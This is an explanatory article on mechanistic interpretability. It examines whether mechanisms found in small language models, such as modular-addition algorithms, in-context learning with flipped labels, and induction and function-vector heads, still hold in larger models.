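# When Mechanisms Change with Model Scale: What Small Language Models Can and Cannot Explain about Large Ones

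## What is a mechanism, and how can it change as models grow?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside such a network when it produces an answer. The field's most detailed findings come from small models because they are the easiest to analyze. A larger model that gives the same answers does not always produce them in the same way, although people often assume it does. In some cases, researchers have looked inside the larger model and found a different process, or found the familiar process playing a much smaller part.

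### The parts of a language model

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them are weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as the strengths of the connections between a network's processing nodes. A model's name often includes its parameter count. For example, Pythia-160M has about 160 million parameters and belongs to a family of research models that comes in many sizes.

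Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest training run it knows of used about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, and finds that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Such figures usually leave out the experiments before the final training run. A newer model can also use less compute than an older one, as Epoch AI reports in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. "Scale" can mean parameters, training data or training compute, so a claim that something changes with scale is hard to check unless its author says which.

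Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. For every position, an attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then brings information from those positions to the current one. Blocks of artificial neurons between the attention heads transform the information at each position separately. Heads and blocks add their output to a shared running total that later layers take as input. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can subtract one head's share, run the model again and see what changes.

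Training has two stages. In pretraining, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months to produce a base model. In post-training, they refine the base model on chosen examples, or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, often according to human preferences. A small base model and a large post-trained one therefore differ in both size and post-training, and the effects of the two can be difficult to separate.

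### Behaviour and mechanism

Two pupils, Mira and Tom, both write that 7 × 8 is 56. Mira has memorized her times tables up to twelve, while Tom adds up sevens on scratch paper. A teacher who marks only the answers can't tell that they use different methods. If the teacher asks for 7 × 23, Tom works out 161 and Mira is stuck. Taking away the scratch paper also reveals the difference, because Mira can still recall 7 × 8 while Tom struggles to work it out.

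A pupil's written answers are behaviour, and the way the pupil reaches them is mechanism. A description of a mechanism must let us predict what would happen if part of it changed. The distinction between behaviour and mechanism also appears in debates about whether language models explain human language. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) recounts a version in which two students passed an exam, but one had cheated. In language models, researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, a small set of connected parts that is enough to reproduce a behaviour on some task. Disabling a part to see what depends on it is called ablation, and is like taking away a pupil's scratch paper.

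Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, produced a pair like Mira and Tom in very small networks. They trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59, which is clock arithmetic on a dial with 59 hours. In the networks they examined most closely, training had arranged the 59 numbers around circles. Some networks then use what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, which adds the two numbers' angles, as an hour hand does when three hours pass after ten o'clock. Others use the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. Networks using either algorithm reach perfect accuracy.

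The formulas show where they differ. For inputs $a$ and $b$, a Clock network gives each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to

$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $w$ sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. The score peaks when $c$ is the right sum. A Pizza network's score carries an extra factor:

$$\big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor shrinks towards zero when $a$ and $b$ sit nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues cut one down to a single circle, its overall accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and for certain differences between $a$ and $b$ it fell to zero. Under the same treatment, a Clock network's accuracy did not depend on that difference. One could have predicted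 these error patterns from the networks' algorithms, but not from the perfect accuracy of the intact networks.

### From the small model to the large one

The inference under examination has four steps:

1. Researchers find the mechanism of a behaviour in a small model.
2. A larger model shows the same behaviour.
3. They assume that the larger model uses the same mechanism.
4. From that mechanism they predict what the larger model will do in new conditions.

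A small-model explanation is an account carried over from a small model to a larger one by these steps. The third step is the weakest, because often the only evidence for it is the second, which concerns only outputs. The fourth step is the reason for the other three, since a mechanism is needed only for conditions nobody has tried yet. In other conditions, the larger model's behaviour can be observed directly.

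Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that researchers could understand a large model by analysing a small one if they could show that the two share an interpretation. Their toy example illustrates why matching scores are not enough to show that. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built a hundred networks for each. All six hundred networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so Sun and Toneva had to compare their internal representations to tell the procedures apart.

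Researchers use small models as testbeds, standing in for target models that are too large or too expensive to study, or that don't exist yet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders know little about how most advanced models are made. Ablation also requires access to a model's internals, which a company can sell answers over the internet without providing. Even with access, the work can require a lot of computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that one current technique can take thousands of processor-hours on a model with nine billion parameters. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) describes a widely held expectation that larger models spread a computation over more parts, making clean ablation harder, but it finds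 that the spread is more closely tied to the design of the attention layers than to size.

Using testbeds can still be reasonable. Biologists often reason from mice to people, and philosophers of science have written much about when this is justified. Researchers might trust a testbed because its outputs match the target's, or because they know how the testbed produces its results and have grounds to think the target works the same way. The second reason gives them mechanism-based confidence. Barez and colleagues describe a closely related difficulty, the "proxy fidelity problem", which arises when researchers train a simplified network to imitate the internals of a larger one. The simplified network may produce the same outputs in a different way, so failing to find a circuit for deception in it does not show that the original has none. There is, if anything, less reason to expect a small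 model to resemble the target internally, since nobody trained it to imitate the target's internals.

### Four kinds of change

A mechanism can fail to carry over from a small model to a large one in several ways, some of which matter more than others.

| Change | What differs in the larger model | Do the outputs still match? | What becomes of the small-model explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | Different parts, or more of them, carry out the same algorithm | Yes | The algorithm holds; the map of parts does not |
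| Reweighting | Two mechanisms coexist, and the balance between them shifts | Often, wherever the two agree | It describes a process that now does less of the work |
| Replacement | A different mechanism produces the same behaviour | Yes, on the inputs already tried | It is false of the larger model |
| Reversal | The behaviour itself turns round | No | Its prediction fails in plain view |

Only reweighting and replacement directly undermine an explanation while the outputs go on matching.

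Relocation is to be expected. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the position of an attention head within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason for the third head of the fifth layer to do the same job in two models, even if they share a design and training data. Trott distinguishes five senses in which two circuits might count as the same: they perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of the space of weights. A relocated mechanism performs the same function in a different position. This matters little for predicting outputs, but it matters a great deal to an engineer who wants to switch off a behaviour by disabling particular heads, because those heads may be doing something else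 in the larger model.

A third pupil, who has memorised the times tables and can also calculate, illustrates reweighting. Both skills give the same answer to 7 × 8, but they can disagree on other questions, for example if the memorised table contained a misprint. The pupil's answer then depends on how much they rely on each skill. Similarly, a small model and a large one may rely on the same mechanisms to different degrees. Zhong and colleagues found signs of such mixtures in their toy networks, where some circles might run the Clock and others the Pizza.

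The same experiments contain an unusually clear case of replacement. Zhong and colleagues varied the width of their networks (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) from 32 to 512, along with how much use each network could make of attention. Networks learned the Clock when attention was strong and the Pizza when it was weak, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. At some fixed strengths of attention, increasing the width alone therefore changes the learned algorithm from the Clock to the Pizza, and accuracy is perfect with either. These are one-layer networks doing a single sum, so we can't infer from them how often replacement happens in language models. They do show that a change in size can cause it without changing the score.

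Reversal is the least likely of the four to mislead, because anyone who runs the larger model can see it. But the outputs alone don't show why the behaviour reversed. The balance between two existing mechanisms may have shifted, or a new mechanism may have appeared.

Whether a change counts as relocation or replacement depends on how finely one describes the process. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for recovering a number from its remainders after several divisions. On that description the two differ only in detail, and a change from one to the other looks more like relocation. The level of detail should depend on what one wants to predict. Predicting which sums fail when only one circle is left, for example, requires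 the finer description, because the answer differs between Clock and Pizza and the coarser description covers both.

Even the small model may not have a single mechanism for a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task often fail on another variant in the same model, and *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports that the algorithm for adding two numbers changes as the task changes. A study that compares a small and a large model on differently worded prompts could therefore attribute to model size a difference caused by the wording.

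### Evidence that a mechanism has changed

Ablation in both models is the best single kind of evidence, because it acts on the mechanism itself. A circuit is necessary if disabling it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when everything outside it is neutralised. Real circuits seldom pass both tests in full. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. Parts outside the circuit may also act as backups, so a negative result is ambiguous. If ablating the large model's counterpart of an important small-model head has little effect, other heads may have taken over the function, a backup may have compensated for the loss, or the large model may use a different mechanism. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires a new search of the large model.

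The next kind of evidence is a discriminating test, on which two candidate mechanisms for the same behaviour predict different results, as 7 × 23 did for Mira and Tom. Such a test needs only outputs, so outsiders can run it on a closed commercial model, and for the largest systems it is often the strongest evidence they can get. It is better at ruling out a candidate than at proving one, because the behaviour could come from a third mechanism that nobody considered. Tom's answer of 161 shows that he did not rely on a table that stops at twelve, but he might have used a calculator.

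Tracing training data ranks below both. These methods look for training text that matches an output word for word, or estimate how far particular training examples shaped it. Barez and colleagues do not generally count them as mechanistic analysis, because the methods attribute a behaviour to the data without examining the computation in between. Finding 7 × 23 in Mira's exercise book would show that she could have memorised the answer, but not that she did. Tracing is more useful for suggesting what to test or for checking a suspicion already raised by ablation, and it requires training data that developers often keep private.

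A score can change without a change in mechanism. Tom may get more sums right next year because he adds more carefully. Similarly, Trott found that heads that attend to the preceding token form earlier in training and reach a higher peak in larger Pythia models, which looks like the same function performed more strongly. A score can also rise because the test questions leaked into the larger model's training data. In that case, the model may be recalling answers instead of calculating them, and we could not tell which from the score alone. A steady score does not show that the mechanism has stayed the same either, as the Clock and Pizza networks demonstrate.

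## Do large models learn from examples that contradict what they know?

A prompt can include a few solved examples before the question. Someone sorting film reviews might paste in several, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and then add a new review with no label. A language model will usually label the new review sensibly with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. The model may be learning the task from the examples, as the name suggests, or the examples may only show that the task is to judge sentiment, which the model can already do from its pretraining. Both explanations predict the same answers when the labels are correct. Testing the model with wrong labels can distinguish between them, because a model that learns from the examples should then make more mistakes.

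### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the labels in the examples with random ones. They tested six language models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets, normally with 16 examples per prompt. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. In several set-ups, swapping the example texts for unrelated sentences lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show the model which labels are available, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out an answer. The model then relies on its semantic priors, the associations it already has with words and labels.

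Most of these models had 13 billion parameters or fewer. GPT-3, with 175 billion, was tested on only six datasets. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the experiment on open models of up to 70 billion parameters. Random labels nearly always made predictions worse, provided the model could do the task. The effect grew with the number of examples, so a test that stops at 16 misses some of it. The probability a model gave the correct label also fell before its top-ranked label changed.

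Random labels hurt larger models more, partly because they can't make a model much worse at a task it already can't do. On a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, random labels lowered the average log-likelihood of the correct label by 0.03 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by 0.22 in the 70-billion-parameter one, but the smaller model was already barely better than guessing. On film reviews, which both models could classify, the drops were much closer, at 0.42 and 0.51.

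Kossen and colleagues also invented a task that no model could have seen in pretraining, which was to distinguish private messages written by two members of the team. Llama 2 models improved at it as the number of examples grew. Models can therefore learn a new relationship from a prompt, but this task doesn't test what happens when the new relationship conflicts with one learned in pretraining.

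### Flipped labels

Random labels contain no consistent rule to learn, whereas systematically swapped ones do. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, which other papers cite as Wei et al., gave models film reviews in which every "positive" had become "negative" and the reverse. They used seven tasks in all:

- the sentiment of film reviews
- the sentiment of financial news
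- whether a sentence is subjective or objective
- what type of question someone is asking
- whether two questions are duplicates
- whether one sentence follows from another
- whether a text is hate speech

The five model families were OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Each prompt contained 16 examples per class, or 32 for a two-class task, and each dataset supplied 100 test questions. The flipped-label test excluded the question-type task, which has six classes. For PaLM, it also excluded the sentence-inference task because the prompts were too long.

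The researchers flipped the labels in the examples but not in the answer key. Suppose a model labels 80 out of 100 reviews correctly when the examples are correct. If it follows the flipped labels perfectly, its score should fall to 20 per cent, because it now gives the wrong label to the 80 reviews it understood and accidentally gives the right label to the 20 it misread. A score well below 50 per cent therefore suggests that the model is following the examples against its priors.

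The accuracy of InstructGPT's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent to 22.5 per cent when all the labels in the examples were flipped. If the model had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7 per cent. The lowest PaLM score was 31 per cent. Smaller models' accuracy stayed relatively flat and often didn't fall below 50 per cent.

A simple formula helps in reading these numbers. Suppose a model follows the flipped labels on a share $f$ of questions and its priors on the rest, and that its accuracy with correct examples is $a$. With every label flipped, its accuracy should be

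$$(1-f)\,a + f\,(1-a).$$

For text-davinci-002 this gives an $f$ of about 84 per cent. The formula is crude because it treats several tasks as one and assumes equal skill with either set of labels. But it shows that a model scoring 50 per cent could be following the examples half the time rather than ignoring them. If $a$ is 50 per cent, $f$ drops out of the formula, so a model that was already guessing will score 50 per cent whether or not it follows the flipped labels.

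### How much of the difference is size?

Lu and colleagues conclude that only large models can override semantic priors. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the middle PaLM model, yet its accuracy fell only to chance when the example labels were flipped. The researchers responded by classing every GPT-3 model as "small", because they all behaved alike. This makes the conclusion partly circular, because if a model can be called small for failing to override its priors, no failure can count against the claim that large models do so.

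Chance-level accuracy could explain some of GPT-3's result. On duplicate questions and sentence inference, the 175-billion-parameter version did no better than chance even with correct labels, so the test could not detect whether it flipped its answers. The sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models were not public, so their ordering by size is an assumption. PaLM offers the cleanest comparison because its three models have the same training data and procedure and differ only in number of parameters.

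The effect also depends on the task. When models classified sentences as subjective or objective, flipped labels lowered accuracy in every family and at every size. Lu and colleagues could not explain why. Small models also sometimes gave answers that were not among the labels, which lowers accuracy without showing that they followed the flipped labels.

Post-training can make models with the same number of parameters give different results. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after further training on tasks written as instructions, and no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance, including the one with 540 billion parameters. Post-training doesn't always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 fell below chance and had also been trained to follow instructions. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on examples with arbitrary symbols for labels restored the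 ability to follow flipped labels, even though that training included no flipped labels.

### Recognising a task and learning one

In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues removed the conflict by replacing "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar". Prior knowledge of those words doesn't help, so a model must learn from the examples which label goes with which kind of review. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, which lost little. On sentence inference, the two smaller PaLM models did no better than chance, while the largest did much better. On four easier datasets, including film reviews, even small models often did better than chance.

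Comparing foo/bar with flipped labels is especially informative for medium-sized models. On film reviews, InstructGPT's text-curie-001 scored 74 points higher with foo/bar than with flipped labels. It could learn a new mapping from examples, but mostly did not use one when the labels were familiar words with the opposite meaning. The prior seems to have competed with learning from the examples and usually overridden it. Instruction tuning changed both processes. Flan-PaLM's 8-billion-parameter model scored 9.6 points higher than its base version on foo/bar, but followed flipped labels less often.

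Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, called the two processes task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, a model identifies a familiar task and applies what it learned about it in pretraining. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from the examples. They measured recognition with random labels, which contain no mapping to learn, and learning with numbers, letters or symbols that were reassigned to the classes for each prompt. They ran both tests on 16 datasets with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, Meta's earlier open family, at sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

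Recognition hardly changed with size. With eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model already beat the guessing baseline by about 10 points, and larger models did only slightly better. Learning improved with both the number of parameters and the number of examples, and it improved more steeply for sentiment than for sentence inference, which is harder. Labels matter little in models that mostly recognise tasks, which explains how Min and colleagues could find them nearly irrelevant.

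GPT-3 is hard to place here as well. Pan and colleagues found that with 16 examples its largest version did as well with meaningless labels as with natural ones. Lu and colleagues found that, on many tasks, the same model's performance dropped the most in its family when they changed the labels to foo/bar. The studies used different datasets, prompts and labels, and those differences are apparently enough to turn a success into a failure. I would not put much weight on any single model's position on the scale.

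The two abilities can also trade off against each other as a model trains. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compared successive snapshots of models during pretraining to find intervals in which one ability rose while the other fell. In some models this happened more than half the time. Across six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the trade-offs began earlier in larger models but were mostly milder. They may be milder because larger models have room to develop both abilities, but the study did not test this.

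All these measurements use outputs, and a difference in outputs does not establish two separate mechanisms. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might handle a "new" mapping by matching it to a pattern from pretraining, which would make task learning an advanced form of task recognition.

### A theory of distraction

Why should larger models pay more attention to the labels? Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, worked out an answer for two artificial settings. In the first, the model is a single simplified attention head. Each example is a list of numbers $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, which is a weighted sum of those numbers. Given $M$ examples and a new input $x_q$, the model predicts

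$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\, x_i^{\top} U x_q,$$

where $U$ is a matrix fixed by pretraining. "Size" here means the rank of $U$, roughly the number of independent directions in the input that the model can use. Shi and colleagues call these directions hidden features. They prove that the best model of rank $r$ keeps the $r$ features along which inputs vary most, and drops the rest.

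Covering more features helps if the labels depend on them and hurts if they don't. Suppose the labels depend only on features that a small model already covers. For models pretrained on long prompts, a larger model of rank $r'$ then has a higher expected squared error, by approximately

$$\frac{r'-r}{M}\,\big(S+\sigma^2\big).$$

$S$ is the strength of the true signal and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of random errors in the labels. With 16 examples and $S = \sigma^2 = 1$, going from rank 4 to rank 8 adds 0.5 to the error. The extra features add only noise, which averages out less when there are fewer examples.

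The second setting is a classification task for a two-layer network, where size means the number of attention heads. The result is similar. If only 4 of 1,024 features are important, a small network that covers just those 4 takes in 3/11 as much noise as a large one that covers all 1,024.

Shi and colleagues then tested Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters on prompts with 16 examples, varying the share with flipped labels. As that share grew, larger models lost more accuracy, while small ones seldom fell below chance. The pattern held for both base and chat models, which makes the study a useful replication on open models. They separately added an irrelevant sentence to each example. Final-layer attention was mainly on the relevant sentence in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, but on both sentences in the 70-billion-parameter version.

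However, the theory describes scattered mistakes, whereas fully flipped labels follow a consistent rule. If every $y_i$ in the regression formula changes sign, so does the prediction, whatever the rank. The smallest model in the theory therefore fits fully flipped labels as closely as the largest. In the classification setting, the optimal network's heads come in mirrored pairs, so reversing every label leaves its output unchanged at every size. In neither setting do labels have a meaning from pretraining that the examples could override. The theory may well explain why larger models are more sensitive to a few wrong labels, but it does not explain why text-davinci-002 fell to 22.5 per cent. A 13-billion-parameter Llama also differs from a 70-billion-parameter one in more than rank and number of heads.

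### Newer small models

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, with up to eight examples per prompt, and concluded that models of this size cannot learn flipped labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition.

The override rate of zero can't support the conclusion, because the metric counts only predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one. These labels always differ, so any model would score zero, even one that followed the flipped examples perfectly.

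The paper's other figures are more useful. On film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the flipped labels in 52.6 per cent of its predictions. This is about chance, but it is still a large change for a model that scored 92.5 per cent with correct examples. The table gives the film-review results for all eight models, each given eight examples. The last column is the share $f$ from the earlier formula.

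| Model | Accuracy with correct labels (%) | Accuracy with flipped labels (%) | Implied share following the flip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 91.9 | 37.4 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5 | 47.4 | 53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 90.7 | 55.8 | 43 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.8 | 60.9 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 52.1 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-1B (instruct) | 84.2 | 66.9 | 25 |
| Gemma-3-4B (instruct) | 90.7 | 81.6 | 11 |
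| Gemma-3-12B (instruct) | 93.1 | 63.0 | 35 |

The base Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters, fell well below chance with only eight flipped examples. It had scored 66.4 per cent with four, so its accuracy was still dropping quickly when the experiment stopped. Lu and colleagues used 32 examples. The instruction-tuned Llama followed the flipped examples less than the base model did, as Flan-PaLM did. The Gemma family shows no steady trend with size. These results fit poorly with the idea that models follow flipped examples only above some large number of parameters, although they come from only one dataset. Newer small models train on far more text than GPT-3 did, and that could matter as much as the number of parameters.

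The number of examples probably matters too. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that models need substantially more examples to adopt flipped sentiment labels than to adopt an assigned persona. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) found that every model they tried, all with roughly 1 billion parameters, scored better against a flipped answer key when given flipped examples than when given none. A model with ordinary priors starts with a low score on that key, so it can improve a good deal and still score below half.

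Labels do affect small models. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes prompts in which every example has the same misleading label. With eight such examples, five models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0 and 12 per cent, against 51 to 86 per cent when the labels were shuffled. Repeating a label requires no mapping from inputs to labels, so this isn't task learning, but it does show that labels in the prompt can override word meaning even in a model with under a billion parameters.

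### Larger open models

Recent work on open models above 12 billion parameters mostly tests related questions. The closest is *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), which covers Qwen3-VL models of 2 to 235 billion parameters. These models take images as well as text, and in some of the tasks the image contradicts the answer that training favours. Examples helped most on those tasks, especially in the 32- and 235-billion-parameter models, and larger models kept improving as the number of examples rose from 16 to 32. This agrees with the 2023 findings, but the examples here were correct and directed the model back to the image, which is different from flipping labels.

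*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) looks inside Gemma 3 models instead. Over certain conversations, the internal signals that separate factual from non-factual answers changed dramatically in the largest model tested, somewhat less in the 12-billion-parameter model, and slightly in the 4-billion-parameter model.

However, on some tasks larger models rely more on their priors than small models do, so they do not always follow the prompt more closely. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), the benefit of ordinary examples on one classification task was 37.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 14.7 for the 32-billion-parameter version. The paper attributes the difference to the larger model extracting less from the examples, though it may have needed them less. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models with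 7 billion parameters almost always repeated a wrong answer planted in the prompt, while a 32-billion-parameter model did so 1 per cent of the time.

Even when large models follow flipped labels, they may not follow them completely. Kossen and colleagues found that, in models of up to 70 billion parameters, performance levelled off when the examples contradicted the model's priors. Adding instructions to the prompt helped, but none made the models switch fully to the flipped labels.

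The evidence suggests that small and large models both rely on prior knowledge and learn from the examples, but in different proportions. Small models can learn new mappings on easy tasks and sometimes follow flipped labels, while large ones are still somewhat influenced by their priors. The balance depends on training data, post-training and the number of examples, as well as parameter count. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) adds some evidence from inside the models by linking task recognition and task learning to different attention heads.

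The most direct evidence comes from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), which studies four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The same kinds of circuit parts appear at all four sizes. One group of heads limits the influence of word meaning on the answer, and this effect grows stronger as the models become better at following flipped labels. A behaviour that Lu and colleagues attributed to large models alone therefore begins to appear in very small ones, at least within this family. Even the largest of the four models is less than a twentieth the size of GPT-3.

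## Do the same attention heads drive in-context learning in small and large models?

Researchers also disable attention heads to identify the parts of a model that do the learning, something tests with flipped labels can't show. Most of this work concerns induction heads, which copy whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task. Experiments on small models made induction heads the leading explanation of in-context learning at every size. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) later disabled both kinds in models of different sizes and found that function-vector heads mattered more, especially in the larger models.

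### How an induction head works

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use the opening of the first Harry Potter novel as an example. The name "Dursleys" keeps returning there, and their models split it into "D", "urs" and "leys". Call "urs" A and "leys" B. Once A B has appeared, two heads in different layers make B more likely the next time A comes up:

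1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "leys" now also holds the information that "urs" came before.
2. When "urs" appears again, the induction head in a later layer looks for a position whose record matches the current token. It finds "leys".
3. The induction head copies "leys" to the current position, which raises the probability of "leys" as the next token.

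A normal one-layer model can't do this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B's position starts with no information in common with the second A, so an earlier layer has to add it.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs the model has never seen together, but it can also lead to wrong predictions. Olsson and colleagues found that once models had induction heads, they got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", which came after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

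### The evidence from small models

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts text after seeing more of it:

$$\text{loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

$L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are a model's average losses at the 50th and 500th tokens, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. In models with more than one layer, $L_{50} - L_{500}$ rose sharply early in training, just as induction heads formed, and then stayed at about 0.4 regardless of model size. A difference of 0.4 means that a typical correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

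Ablation showed that nearly all of this improvement in small attention-only models came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, then acquired it.

From this and other evidence they proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too. They were open about how the evidence weakened with size, and graded it themselves:

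| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention layers only | Small models that also have neuron blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" has no ablations for its full-scale models, so its argument about them relies heavily on their resemblance to small ones. Large models also form induction heads, at a similar point in training and with a similar rise in the loss difference. In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that met the strict definition did more than copy. One linked corresponding words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another, given lines such as "purple frog: 2", put about 65 per cent of its attention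 on earlier lines of the right category. These examples make it plausible that induction heads support abstract learning, but they are too few to show how much of that learning depends on them.

The alternative that Olsson and colleagues found most compelling is that other mechanisms in larger models could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. Larger models have more heads and therefore more room for such mechanisms.

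### Function-vector heads

A function vector is a list of numbers that encodes a task. For example, adding the antonym vector to a model's internal state can make the model produce opposites, even when the prompt contains no examples of them (Wang, 2026, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*).

Yin and Steinhardt look for the heads that carry such vectors in three steps. For antonyms, the procedure works like this:

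1. Run the model on many correct prompts, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", and average one head's output over them.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, giving "hot: short, tall: cold, big:". The examples no longer show the task, and the model has less reason to answer "small".
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of "small" rises.

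In symbols, for a head $h$ and a task $t$,

$$\text{function-vector score}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; h := \bar h_t) - P(y \mid \tilde p),$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ the right answer and $\bar h_t$ the head's average output on correct prompts. The final score is an average over many prompts and tasks.

The induction score uses a list of 50 random tokens, $r_1$ to $r_{50}$, followed by the same list again, $r'_1$ to $r'_{50}$. At each token in the second list, an induction head should attend to the token that came next in the first:

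$$\text{induction score}(h) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} A_h(r'_i \to r_{i+1}).$$

Here $A_h(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$ is the share of head $h$'s attention from token $r'_i$ that goes to token $r_{i+1}$. The score runs from 0 to 1.

The induction score measures where a head attends on meaningless text, while the function-vector score measures how much a head helps the model answer correctly in a few-shot task (a task shown by a few examples). Any comparison based on few-shot accuracy therefore favors function-vector heads, because they were selected for something very close to it.

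### Removing one kind at a time

Yin and Steinhardt studied seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored the heads on 26 tasks and tested the effect of ablation on 19 others, with ten examples in each prompt. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average output across tasks. They ablated between 1 and 20 per cent of a model's heads at a time, starting with the highest-scoring.

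The first ablations seemed to partly support both explanations. Removing function-vector heads hurt in-context learning the most, but removing induction heads also hurt it more than removing random heads did.

That comparison is confounded, because damage that appears to come from losing induction heads could come from losing function-vector heads. The top 2 per cent of heads by induction score hardly overlap with the top 2 per cent by function-vector score, and in seven of the twelve models they don't overlap at all. However, function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score. In a model with 1,024 heads, removing the top 20 per cent by induction score removes about 205 heads, probably including many of the best function-vector heads.

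Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, this time keeping any induction head that ranked in the top 2 per cent by function-vector score, and any function-vector head that ranked in the top 2 per cent by induction score. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still hurt it badly, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. At 70 million parameters, removing either kind had a similar effect.

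The exclusion test is good evidence because it was run in both directions. If accuracy depended only on heads that combine both functions, sparing those heads should have protected it whichever type of head was ablated, but it did so in only one case. Still, the test shows only that purely inductive heads are dispensable for these tasks. A head that scores high on both measures might still depend on its ability to match and copy.

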